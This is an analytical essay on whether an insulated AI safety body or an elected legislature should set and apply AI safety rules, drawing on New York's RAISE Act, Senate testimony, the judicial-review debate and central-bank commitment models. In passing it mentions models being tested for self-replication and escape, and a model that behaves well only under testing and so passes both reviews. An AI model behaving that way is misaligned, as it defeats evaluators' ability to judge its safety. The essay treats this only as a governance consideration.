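# Should a Dedicated Safety Body or a General Legislature Hold AI Safety Principles?

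## What does it mean to hold AI safety principles, and who could do it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety principles are general commitments about how much risk from AI is acceptable, such as "no release without adequate safeguards." To apply a principle like this, someone has to work out which safeguards are adequate for a given model and revise the answer when the technology changes.

Two kinds of public institution could hold AI safety principles. A general legislature is an elected assembly that makes law on every subject, such as the US Congress or the UK Parliament. A dedicated safety body is a public institution whose only legal task is AI safety. Its supporters usually also want it to have some insulation, meaning legal or practical features that make it hard for politicians to steer. The United States has a commission for nuclear power and an agency for the environment, but it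 had no equivalent for AI when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for one in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026).

### Four tasks inside one principle

An example of an AI safety principle is the rule that a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) may not release a model whose risk of catastrophic harm is unacceptable. To "hold" this rule is to have final authority over it, which covers four separate tasks.

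Holding an AI safety principle involves four tasks. The first is to write the rule, which means deciding, for example, that catastrophe is the harm to prevent, that release is the moment to control, and that smaller companies are exempt. The second is to make the rule measurable, because an engineer can't test a model against a word like "unacceptable". A usable rule would state how many deaths or how much damage counts as a catastrophe, which tests a model must take, and what result fails it. The third is to apply the rule by reading the results for a particular model and deciding whether it may be released, probably while the company disputes the reading. The fourth is to revise the rule after an accident, or when a new kind of model makes the old tests useless.

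Different institutions can do each of these, as happened in New York. In June 2025 the state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which came close to the example rule. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), the bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators wrote the rule but left much of its measurable content to the companies. The bill text from the New York State Senate required each developer's safety protocol to describe the testing procedure for judging whether a model posed such a risk, so each company would have designed the test for its own models.

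Negotiators removed the ban, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the law firm Wiley mentions no such ban in its summary of the final act, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's whole text with California's AI safety law or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise took much of its wording from the California law.

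That final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, divides the tasks among several parties. Legislators defined catastrophic risk, broadly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million set and publish their own thresholds for that risk, and they still decide whether to release a model. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a company breaking its own published framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue regulations, and from January 2028 it will report to the governor and legislature with any recommended changes to the act.

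Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe two deficits behind arrangements like this one. The technical deficit is that legislatures and regulators both struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. The democratic deficit arises if they rely on industry to supply the technical standards, because private companies then make choices about values that publicly accountable people should make. On their account, regulators have the technical deficit as well as legislatures, so setting up a specialised body does not by itself remove it.

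### The range of institutions

A legislature can write detailed requirements into a statute, or it can delegate, which means giving another body the power to make decisions. The law that delegates this power sets the body's mandate, meaning its task and its powers.

The principles could go to a ministry or department run by a politician in the government of the day. A minister with power to make rules can change them as soon as the government's priorities change. An agency under a minister or president has its own staff and a narrower mandate, but its head still answers to that politician. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has a single administrator whom the president can dismiss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has five commissioners, whom Congress gave staggered five-year terms and legal protection against dismissal. Sunstein treats these two agencies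 as alternative models for AI and leans towards the commission, because several members deliberate more and bring in more perspectives. Advisory bodies, such as the US National AI Advisory Committee, created in 2022 to advise the president, can recommend a threshold but cannot require companies to follow it.

Where a safety body sits within government also matters. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, compared three possible locations in its 2023 draft memo *Options for an AI Governance Entity*. A standalone agency would gather expertise in one place and build institutional memory, but it would take time and money to set up, might struggle to recruit, and could take decisions away from regulators who know their sectors. An office inside an existing department would be cheaper, but the department's older mission could narrow the office's focus. A unit in the president's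 executive office could bring the other regulators together but could not regulate anything directly.

### The devices of insulation

Each device of insulation closes a different route by which politicians could steer a body's decisions.

For-cause protection restricts dismissal, the most direct way to pressure an official. The president may remove a protected official only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a commissioner who blocks the release of a popular model cannot lawfully be fired for it. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, examined the statutes of 81 US federal agencies and found a clause of this kind in 23. They argued that it works largely by making dismissal politically damaging, since the Supreme Court had never defined the grounds. Yet in *Dismantling Independence*, the Partnership for Public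 Service counted 20 protected board members whom President Trump fired or tried to fire in just over a year. The Supreme Court has now ended the protection for most US agencies.

A fixed term protects an official from quieter pressure. A president needs little explanation to ease out an official who has no set term, but cutting a fixed term short invites questions, which in the United States the Senate can ask when it considers the successor. If the term outlasts the president's own, the president also can't use the prospect of reappointment to influence the official. However, Datla and Revesz note that long terms increase the risk that officials come to depend on their staff, and the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

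Staggered terms need a board with several members. Because the seats fall vacant in different years, an incoming government cannot replace everyone at once. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have staggered terms of fourteen years. On many other boards, the president can choose and demote the chair, who usually controls the agenda and the staff. This power restores some of the influence that the president loses through staggered terms.

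Party balance rules limit how many seats one party may hold, so a president cannot pack the board with allies even after several vacancies. Datla and Revesz cite an empirical study by Daniel Ho, who found that members' party affiliation strongly predicted their votes even after controlling for the appointing president's party. The rule therefore constrains presidents, but it also tends to lengthen vacancies, because a president has little reason to nominate an opponent. A board with too few members cannot decide anything.

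If a safety body has its own funding, for instance from industry fees, a legislature or minister cannot punish an unwelcome decision by cutting its budget. Sunstein suggests that AI companies might fund an AI commission but treats the idea as unsettled. One reason for doubt is that a body funded by the industry may become reluctant to shrink it.

A safety body with its own rulemaking power can change binding requirements without a minister's signature or a new statute, although courts can still review what it does. This power guards against neglect as much as interference. Without it, a deadlocked legislature could leave companies using a safety test that stopped being informative two model generations ago.

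AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* describes independence as a bundle of features that no agency has in full. Datla and Revesz likewise found no feature common to every agency called independent. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has no explicit clause in its statute barring the removal of commissioners without cause.

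A legislature can usually abolish a safety body that it created by passing another law. The exceptions are bodies that rest on a constitution or a treaty, like the European Central Bank, which no national parliament can abolish alone. Legislators also keep less drastic tools. Scherer lists the budget, oversight hearings and the power to take back what they delegated in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2016 article on which institutions suit which parts of AI regulation. Legislators can also pass a law to override a single decision. But legislatures seldom apply rules to individual cases, so even a very detailed AI statute would leave that task to officials, prosecutors or courts. The choice between a safety body and a legislature is therefore a matter of how many of the four tasks the body gets and how hard it is for politicians to take them back.

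### How the proposal entered politics

The AI Now Institute, a US research group, traces proposals for an AI regulator back to 2017, years before ChatGPT. Many were for an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which vets new medicines before companies may sell them. The idea drew national political attention on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

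*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator John Kennedy asking each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it could replicate itself and escape into the wild, and audits by independent experts. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked for an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he thought should be easy to create.

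Senator Dick Durbin was just as frank about the Senate, saying that it existed to slow things down and that its record on fast-moving technology was humbling. Christina Montgomery of IBM raised the main objection, arguing that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that the country should not delay action on present risks. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed.

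Altman's plan left open who would do the second task. The law firm Pillsbury observed that either Congress or the agency could have defined the categories of capability that required a licence. Two days after the hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission whose remit would include AI. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* backed a focused and agile agency but was wary of licences, arguing that they protect companies that already hold them because a challenger must win over the licensing authority before it can compete. The AI Now Institute raised the related dangers of capture and of "check-box certification", in which companies meet the formal requirements but do little else.

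Altman's own enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

### The two positions

The case for a dedicated body starts with the need for full-time specialists. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is largely a question of fact that only such specialists can answer, and it comes up whenever a company is ready to release a model. Legislators divide their attention among all subjects and learn about technology mostly from hearings and lobbyists. Scherer cites a party committee that advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time leaders expected them to spend on either hearings and votes or meeting constituents. Voters also reward legislators more for the visible benefits of a new product than for preventing a disaster.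 Officials with one task and secure tenure can refuse a popular release and keep refusing it after the government changes.

Defenders of the legislature argue that deciding which risks are "unacceptable" is a value judgement. No test result can establish how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept in return for better medicine or faster growth. The consequences fall on everyone, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong but not commissioners. Officials whose only task is safety may also give too little weight to the downsides of caution. The argument for the legislature would still have some force even if specialists made fewer mistakes, because it rests partly on each citizen's equal right to a say, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron separates from the likelihood of reaching right answers.

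Scherer would have legislatures set the goals and the acceptable level of public risk, and agencies work out the substantive content. Suppose a rule fails any model that evaluators estimate has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to mass deaths. Choosing that figure over one in 1,000 is a decision about acceptable risk, so under this division it belongs to the legislature. But it takes technical skill to know whether any existing test can tell the two apart, and a legislature without that skill may pick a number that nobody can measure. The safety body may lack the skill too. Scherer points out that when a technology is young, the only people able to assess its risks may be those developing it, and private companies can pay them more than a public agency can.

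## Does the form of an institution change what it decides?

A legislature could hire the same engineers as a safety body and read the same test results. So it matters which of them holds AI safety principles only if an institution's form (how it gets its members, what they may consider, and how they vote) affects its decisions or people's reasons to accept them.

David Hume asked whether the form of a government matters, or whether its success depends only on the character of the people who run it. Alexander Pope took the second view, writing "Whate'er is best administer'd is best." Hume saw that if Pope was right, most arguments about constitutions were a waste of time. In *Political Political Theory*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford, Waldron (2013) replied that students of politics should study both character and institutions. But he suggested that institutions deserve special study because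 people can design them to "outwit and outflank" the moods and flaws of whoever is in office.

In the University of Oxford's *Professor Jeremy Waldron delivers the inaugural Chichele Lecture*, Waldron explained that thinkers since Hume have given institutions priority over virtue because a good institution might serve the general good whether or not the people who run it are virtuous. He complained that recent philosophers had written a great deal about ideals such as justice and too little about the institutions that pursue them.

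For-cause protection is a device of this kind. It can't give a timid commissioner courage, but it makes refusing a popular release less risky. Legislatures have such devices too, including second chambers and repeated readings, which make ordinary politicians reconsider a bill before passing it. So the general claim that form matters doesn't favour either side. Whittington, in *In Defense of Legislatures*, argued that Waldron's defence of legislatures paid too little attention to how form affects outcomes, and so underestimated how far a legislature can stray from what the public wants.

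### The case against judicial review

Waldron compares courts and legislatures in more detail than any other pair of institutions. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that judges should not have the last word when citizens disagree about rights. His target is "strong" judicial review, in which a court can refuse to apply a statute, as the US Supreme Court can. He objects much less to "weak" review. A British court, for example, can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force unless Parliament changes it.

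The paper does not discuss AI and explicitly excludes the review of administrative decisions. A safety body is an administrative body that a statute can overrule, so the whole argument needs some adapting before it applies.

Waldron makes four assumptions about the society he has in mind:

- Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, including a legislature that all adults can vote for.
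- Its courts are also in good order, and they are independent and mostly unelected.
- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- They still disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what those rights require.

The last assumption creates the problem. Such a society can't adopt the rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights, because people disagree about which decisions violate rights. "Release the model unless it is unacceptably dangerous" fails as a procedure for the same reason. People need a way to settle the question that both sides can accept before they know who will win.

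Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons for choosing a procedure. Outcome-related reasons favour a procedure because it is more likely to reach the right answer, while process-related reasons favour it whatever answer it reaches. In his example, the parent of a child misbehaving on a bus should decide whether to discipline the child, even if another passenger would decide better.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that only outcomes count, so he would give the enforcement of rights to whichever procedure is likely to enforce them best at a given time and place, with the fewest side effects. Aileen Kavanagh, a legal scholar, points out that people often don't need to agree on the right answers to judge which procedure that is. They can look at how each institution makes decisions, what influences its members and how people bring claims to it. For example, people who disagree about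 how dangerous AI models are could still agree that an evaluator hoping for a job at the developer is a poor judge of its products.

Waldron accepts Kavanagh's point but thinks Raz overlooks a country's reason to settle its own disputes even if a neighbouring government would settle them better. He also notes, as Raz admits, that Raz's test can count for or against a legislature. Legislators may be biased because a decision affects their interests. But people whom a decision doesn't affect may not try very hard to find out what is fair, and a legislature has representatives from every part of the country partly to guard against this.

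### How courts and legislatures give reasons

Defenders of courts say that courts have several advantages in reaching right answers, and Waldron disputes each of them. One claimed advantage is that judges see how a law affects a real person. Waldron replies that almost nothing about that person remains in the case by the time it reaches a high court, and that advocacy groups often chose the plaintiff to illustrate a general argument. Defenders also say that a bill of rights gives judges a text to focus on, but Waldron replies that its drafters often picked vague words because they couldn't agree on anything more precise.

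Their other claim is that courts give reasons. Legislators also give reasons in debate, and Waldron thinks theirs are often better. He compares a 1966 British House of Commons debate on a bill to liberalise abortion law with the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). The debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Members of both main parties spoke on each side, discussing the status of the fetus and the situation of pregnant women, and an opponent of the bill praised the quality of the debate. The Court's opinion runs to about fifty pages, and by Waldron's count only a couple of paragraphs deal with the moral importance of reproductive rights.

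He attributes the difference to the form of the two institutions. Unelected judges worry about whether they have the authority to decide, so they fill their opinions with the texts and precedents that authorise them. Elected legislators don't have this worry and can discuss the merits directly. If he is right, an institution's form changes how it reasons, even when its members are equally able and well-meaning.

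Waldron's evidence is thin. He chose the 1966 Commons debate as a fine example, and the House had suspended its usual party discipline for it. He concedes that legislative reasoning can also be "a disgrace" when majorities panic or repeat slogans, but he counts this as a malfunction, whereas he counts legalism as courts doing what people expect of them. Much of his argument depends on that choice, because it lets him judge legislatures at their best. He gives a reason for it in *Judges as moral reasoners*, where he warns against glimpsing a noisy legislature and concluding that no responsible moral debate is going on. A commentary on his later book, *What Makes a Political Theory Political*, objects that he idealises legitimacy much as other philosophers idealise justice.

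A safety body would probably share some of the courts' legalism, because its officials would also be unelected and companies would sue over its decisions. A refusal to approve a model would therefore be easier to defend if it showed that the statute allowed it and that the model had failed a published test. The decision might say little about whether the model's benefits were worth the risk, although that may be what people really disagree about. But a safety body could investigate more freely than a court, which waits for someone to sue and then hears two opposing sides. It could open an inquiry itself, commission tests and ask anyone for evidence.

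### "Why them? Why not me?"

Waldron concludes that outcome-related reasons are at best inconclusive and that process-related reasons almost all favor the legislature. He imagines a citizen who has lost on a question of rights and reasonably thinks the decision was wrong. She asks why these particular people got to decide, and why their voting procedure didn't give more weight to the members who agreed with her.

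A legislature can justify both who decides and how they decide. Each citizen has an equal vote in choosing its roughly five hundred members. Those members then decide by majority vote, which gives each member's opinion as much weight as possible while counting all opinions equally. Together, the election and the majority vote approximate a vote of all citizens.

The Supreme Court's authority is harder to justify. An elected president nominated its nine justices and an elected Senate confirmed them, but Waldron calls this justification "staggeringly inadequate" compared with the legislature's. The justices also decide by majority vote, but the fairness argument for it doesn't apply to them, because they represent nobody and so can't demand equal weight as citizens' representatives can.

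The same question would arise for a commission that votes three to two to block a model. Waldron suspects that any defence of majority voting by such a group would treat it as a mere technical device or rely on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Under that theorem, if each member is right more than half the time and they judge independently, a majority is right more often than the average member. Suppose five commissioners are each right 70% of the time; their majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than any one of them.

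Waldron notes that the theorem also favours larger groups. An assembly of 435 members who are each right 51% of the time would be right about 66% of the time. But that figure assumes 435 independent judgements, and legislators who vote with their party make far fewer. So a small panel of specialists could well be right more often than a large assembly on a technical question. This argument for the panel depends on its results, though, so it would fail if the panel turned out not to be very good.

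Waldron accepts that if one institution were clearly better at determining what rights people have, this would weigh "very heavily indeed" in its favour, but he thinks nobody has shown that courts are better at this.

### Which arguments apply to a safety body?

If a citizen asks "Why them?", an official at a safety body has a better answer than a Supreme Court justice. The legislature that the citizen helped to elect gave the body its task and can overrule it by passing an ordinary law. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, the best-known reply to Waldron, makes this point about courts whose decisions a simple majority can reverse. He argues that if a majority wants such a check because it expects better results, setting one up is an exercise of majority rule. He compares it with the nonpartisan commissions that draw electoral districts in some US states. Most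 of the process-related objection therefore does not apply when the reviewer is an agency operating under a statute.

Waldron argues that even if a legislature can override a reviewer, the deck can still be "stacked," because the reviewer's decision becomes the starting point and its prestige makes it hard to reverse. Canadian legislatures, for example, may pass a law "notwithstanding" many of the rights in the Canadian Charter, but they rarely do. He thinks the problem with the clause is that legislators who use it seem to be rejecting a right when they only disagree with the judges about what it requires.

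Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose a safety body finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and most legislators think it has set the bar too high. A vote to override would look like a vote for danger. In the United States, the override would also need both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature, so the body's decision would stand if they deadlocked. Fallon replies that every procedure obstructs the current majority to some degree, as does the gap between elections. That seems enough to show that an overridable body can be legitimate, but not that legislators could use the override in practice. A legislature that wants a usable override would have to design it with these obstacles in mind.

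Another argument for independence is that a legislature checking its own laws against rights acts as judge in its own cause. Ronald Dworkin, a leading defender of judicial review, made this argument, according to *Constitutionalism beyond Manicheanism*. Waldron answers that this is true of anyone with the last word. A safety body with final say over its own thresholds would also be judging its own cause.

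Waldron also rejects the idea that judges merely hold a society to its earlier promises, like the sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast. He says this works when a constraint guards against a lapse such as panic, but not when people have honestly changed their minds about a question on which they always disagreed. Both could happen with AI. A body that keeps a safety test in place during the excitement over a new product is guarding against a lapse, but it is blocking a change of mind if it still won't move after voters have reconsidered how much risk they will accept. Fallon adds that a healthy society may still want protection against a later decline in its politics. However, officials inside the body may not be able to tell a lapse from a change of mind.

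A footnote by Waldron limits the legislature's claim. He says Dworkin persuaded him that a majority vote is the wrong way to choose who must leave an overcrowded lifeboat. But a vote is a fair way to choose between general rules for deciding, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest. By the same reasoning, an assembly has a strong claim to decide how much risk any AI model may pose, but a much weaker claim to vote on whether a particular company's model meets that limit.

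### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Waldron himself isn't sure that every legislature meets his first assumption. He suggests the United States may have developed "peculiar legislative pathologies," and he calls the way it draws electoral districts disgraceful. He has similar doubts about New Zealand, which has no second chamber. In a lecture there, he questioned Parliament's use of urgency and the government's influence over lawmaking, according to the Maxim Institute's *Parliamentary Recklessness* (2008).

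AI raises a further problem, because a legislature can be in good working order, in his sense, and still be slow. He praises second chambers, committee scrutiny and several rounds of debate, all of which take time. Even a Congress that met his standard might be too slow for this work, since it could spend two years on a safety test that becomes outdated in one.

The assumption of good faith holds better for some participants than for others. Waldron's sign of good faith is that people's opinions don't simply follow their interests, as when many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. Ordinary citizens who disagree about AI risk probably pass this test, since most of them could gain from better models and could also die in a catastrophe. Developers are in a different position because they collect much of the profit from a release, would bear only part of the harm from a disaster,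 and have much of the evidence that everyone else needs. Waldron says his core argument doesn't cover cases where the winning side in a vote is also the side with the most to gain.

Some of the people at risk can't vote because they are children or not yet born. The closest case in the paper is a minority that faces prejudice and can't find allies. Waldron accepts that judges may protect such a group better than politicians can, since judges need not fear an angry public. But this works only if the elite sympathize with the group more than ordinary people do. If voters are more cautious about AI than officials are, insulating officials from voters would make future people less safe.

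Waldron's assumption about disagreement fits only part of AI safety. The disputes in the paper are moral ones, such as what free speech requires. How much AI risk to accept is also a moral question, but what a given model can do is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's equal right to a say. On questions of fact, one institution could be clearly superior, which by his own account would count heavily. Whether a safety body is superior depends on its staff and record.

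Even if an assumption fails and the legislature is in bad shape, it doesn't follow that another institution should take over. Waldron would ask whether the legislature can be repaired and whether the alternative is any better. A court may share the legislature's prejudices, and a safety body may depend on the same companies as the legislature for money or information. He also mentions speculation that US state legislatures behave irresponsibly because they know the courts will correct them, though he says he doesn't know how far this is true. A safety body might have the same effect, since legislators could vote for a vague principle and leave someone else to take the blame for applying it.

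### Fallon's case for a second veto

Fallon thinks there is a case for judicial review even if courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights, because some mistakes are worse than others. In a US federal criminal trial, all twelve jurors must agree to convict. A majority vote with a lower standard of proof would produce fewer mistakes in total, but people accept the extra mistakes because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Likewise, if violating a right is worse than protecting it too much, a law that might violate rights should have to get past both the legislature and a court.

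Safety regulation often rests on a similar judgement. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule describes precautionary principles, which put the burden of uncertainty on whoever wants to introduce something new. His examples include the tests that a drug must pass before it is sold and that a nuclear plant must pass before it operates.

A hypothetical example shows what a second veto would do for AI. Two reviewers examine every model before release. Each wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 20% of safe ones.

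| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 4% | 36% |
| Both must approve, errors half correlated | 12% | 28% |
| Both must approve, identical errors | 20% | 20% |
| One approval is enough, independent errors | 36% | 4% |

If two reviewers must both approve a model, and each independently misjudges 20% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, an unsafe model gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Both approve a safe model 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so they block the other 36%.

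The effect is weaker when the reviewers' errors tend to coincide. If r is the correlation between their errors, the share of unsafe models that both approve is 0.04 + 0.16r, which is 12% at r = 0.5. At r = 1 the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, so it adds cost and delay without catching any more unsafe models.

The value of the second veto depends on how common unsafe models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 models in every 1,000 are unsafe. A single reviewer approves 2 of those and blocks 198 of the 990 safe ones. Two independent reviewers approve 0.4 unsafe models on average and block about 356 safe ones. The second reviewer therefore prevents 1.6 wrongful approvals and causes about 158 wrongful blocks, or 99 for each approval prevented. It does more good than harm only if approving an unsafe model is more than 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one.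 If 100 models in every 1,000 were unsafe, that threshold would be 9 times. Correlation between the reviewers' errors doesn't change these ratios, because it reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion.

The case for a second veto is much stronger for catastrophic risks than for AI harms in general. A mistake that could kill thousands of people would probably pass the 99-to-1 test, but a model that sometimes gives bad legal advice probably wouldn't.

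Fallon recognizes that his argument could justify adding more and more vetoes. He answers that the drawbacks of caution must be weighed too, and that a new veto helps most when its holder has a distinctive perspective. Courts have one, he argues, because they see concrete cases that legislators didn't foresee. A distinctive perspective keeps the correlation in the table low. Two AI reviewers who both relied on the developer's own tests would miss nearly the same problems, and a model that behaved well only under testing could pass both reviews. For the same reason, a legislature that simply accepted its safety body's technical advice would be a weak second check.

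### What the argument leaves open

Fallon calls his case "uneasy" because it relies on premises he does not try to prove, including that legislative action threatens rights more often than inaction does. This premise is a problem for AI, where the immediate danger comes from a company releasing a model and a law may be the protection against it. Each chamber that must pass a safety bill, and each president who may veto it, can block that protection. The extra vetoes then work like the rule in the bottom row of the table, which blocks a model only if both reviewers object and lets 36% of unsafe models through. A safety body that needed the legislature's approval for every rule would have the same defect. To get the result Fallon wants, the law would have to forbid release until the company had both permissions.

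Fallon also says that his argument has no force when fundamental rights conflict, so that overprotecting one person's rights means underprotecting another's. Supporters of fast AI development can use this point to argue that if a blocked model would have helped find a treatment sooner, patients die because of the block. One could reply that a delayed treatment still arrives, while deaths in a catastrophe can't be undone. But that reply is a claim about the size and permanence of the two harms, and someone has to defend it for the particular kind of model rather than rely on a general preference for caution.

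Waldron treats fairness as a separate question from results, but Fallon thinks it partly depends on them. Few people call it unfair that one juror can prevent a conviction. Most people also accept that the Federal Reserve sets interest rates without a vote in Congress, because they expect it to do the job better than Congress would. On this view, a safety body that made terrible mistakes rarer could make a whole system of government more legitimate, even though the body's officials were unelected.

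Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that it makes no sense to say one institution produces better outcomes than another, so we can judge only the quality of their processes. Waldron and Fallon both assume that questions about rights have correct answers, against which we could in principle measure a court or a legislature. Hutchinson thinks that a democracy has no such standard outside its own debates and decisions. Since judicial review does badly on process, he concludes that the case against it is even stronger than Waldron thought.

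Applied to AI, this objection is partly right. The table above depends on someone having already sorted models into safe and unsafe. Where to draw that line is a question about acceptable risk, and a safety body that drew it alone couldn't defend its choice by citing its low error rate. But Hutchinson is writing about moral truth, whereas if a model helps someone release a virus, people die regardless of what voters agreed. Once a legislature has set the acceptable level of risk, an evaluator's estimate can be wrong, and some evaluators will be wrong less often than others.

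Hutchinson would keep several vetoes but take them away from judges. If a body is to review laws, he wants it to include people who are not lawyers and to involve citizens directly. Its members could even have special protection of tenure, so he doesn't object to every form of insulation. He also suggests that fundamental laws might lapse every ten years so that each generation could choose its own. A safety body built this way might have its engineers estimate a risk and ask a panel of citizens whether it is acceptable. Its thresholds would need to lapse much more often than every ten years.

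## Why would elected politicians give up control over safety decisions?

A legislature that creates an insulated safety body gives away power it could have kept. Economists explain this by arguing that some powers hurt the government that holds them, because people expect the government to use them and act on that expectation. By giving such a power away, the government can make a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because the government can't easily go back on it.

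### Why a sensible government breaks its promises

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the argument its modern form. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain and says it won't build dams and levees there. Anyone who believed this would stay away. But people know that the government will protect the plain once enough houses stand on it, so they build the houses, and army engineers later build the levees. A law against building houses there would have avoided the expense.

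Nobody in this example is foolish or corrupt. At each point the government makes the best choice given what has already happened, and it takes the future into account. But according to Kydland and Prescott, nothing makes a later government consider how expectations of its choices affected what people did earlier. Their argument is therefore broader than the one about Ulysses and the mast, because it applies even to a government that never panics.

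Governments are tempted to be too strict in granting patents. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, so a government that decided case by case would refuse protection. Inventors would foresee this and invent less.

### The central bank model

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out the argument for inflation. The version below is a common simplification, with output in place of their unemployment rate. Each year, workers and employers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect, pe. Then a shock e, such as an oil crisis, hits the economy, and the government chooses actual inflation, p. Output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, is

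y = p − pe + e

Inflation above what people expected raises output, because it makes labour cheaper for employers who have already agreed on wages. The government wants to keep this loss as small as possible:

p² + L(y − k)²

Here k is the government's target for output and L is the weight it puts on hitting that target. The target is above normal output because, as Barro and Gordon explain, taxes and unemployment benefits tend to keep employment below its best level. They assume the government wants exactly what the public wants.

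Suppose k = 2, L = 1 and there is no shock. If people expect zero inflation and the government delivers it, the loss is 0 + 2² = 4. If the government creates 1% inflation instead, output rises by 1% and the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2, so a promise of zero inflation isn't credible. But if people expect 1%, the government's best choice is 1.5%, and expectations match policy only at 2%. There, output is back to normal and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, twice the loss if the government could have kept its promise.

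In general, the government's best choice is p = L(pe + k − e)/(1 + L). Shocks average zero and people's expectations are right on average, so pe = Lk. Putting this back into the equations gives

p = Lk − eL/(1 + L) and y = e/(1 + L)

Average inflation is Lk, and a share 1/(1 + L) of each shock reaches output.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. In the example, replacing a government with L = 1 by a banker with L = 0.25 cuts average inflation from 2% to 0.5%, but raises the share of each shock that reaches output from 50% to 80%. If an oil crisis would lower output by 5% without a response, the government would let inflation rise enough to limit the fall to 2.5%, while the banker would let output fall by 4%.

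The table gives the average loss to a society whose own weight is L = 1, for shocks with a standard deviation of 2 or 5.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Share of shock reaching output | Loss, smaller shocks | Loss, larger shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government (L = 1) | 2% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 20.5 |
| Strict banker (L = 0.25) | 0.5% | 0.8 | 7.0 | 21.3 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (L = 0) | 0% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 29.0 |
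| Perfect rule that nobody can break | 0% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 16.5 |

Insulation makes policy steadier but worsens its response to shocks. With smaller shocks, the strict banker does better than both the government and the banker who ignores output. With larger shocks, the strict banker does slightly worse than the government, and a milder banker with a weight of about 0.6 would do better than both. Rogoff likewise found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

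The perfect rule does best in both columns, and it doesn't need an independent central bank. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that a "technical institute" could apply it. But whoever wrote the rule would have to foresee every kind of shock.

Economists have looked for arrangements that come closer to the perfect rule. Debelle and Fischer describe one by Susanne Lohmann, in which the government can overrule the banker but suffers a penalty for doing so. In her model, the government never overrules the banker, because the threat makes the banker respond more strongly to large shocks. An override can therefore be useful even if legislators never use it, but only if the officials believe they might.

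Carl Walsh's alternative is to appoint a central banker who shares society's goals and cut the banker's pay as inflation rises. A suitably low inflation target can have the same effect, according to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, at least if changes in output don't persist from year to year.

### What would this mean for AI releases?

Economists have applied the same reasoning to safety rules for banks, for example in Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*. The analogy to AI can illustrate the problem but can't show how large it is.

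Suppose a law forbids the release of any model without adequate safeguards. A developer spends billions of dollars on a model, which then fails the safety test. Customers are waiting for it, pension funds own shares in the company, and a foreign rival is about to release something similar. Even a government that sincerely supported the law might decide that a release with a few extra precautions is better than writing off the investment. If the developer expects this, it has less reason to spend money on safeguards, just as people who expect the government to build levees have less reason to avoid the flood plain. A safety body that ministers can't easily overrule would change what the developer expects. Most of the benefit would come before any model failed a test, because developers would work on safeguards while building their models.

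The patent example suggests a careful developer might want a dedicated safety body too. Passing every safety test would be worth more to the developer if officials could resist pressure to ban its model anyway after an accident at another company or before an election.

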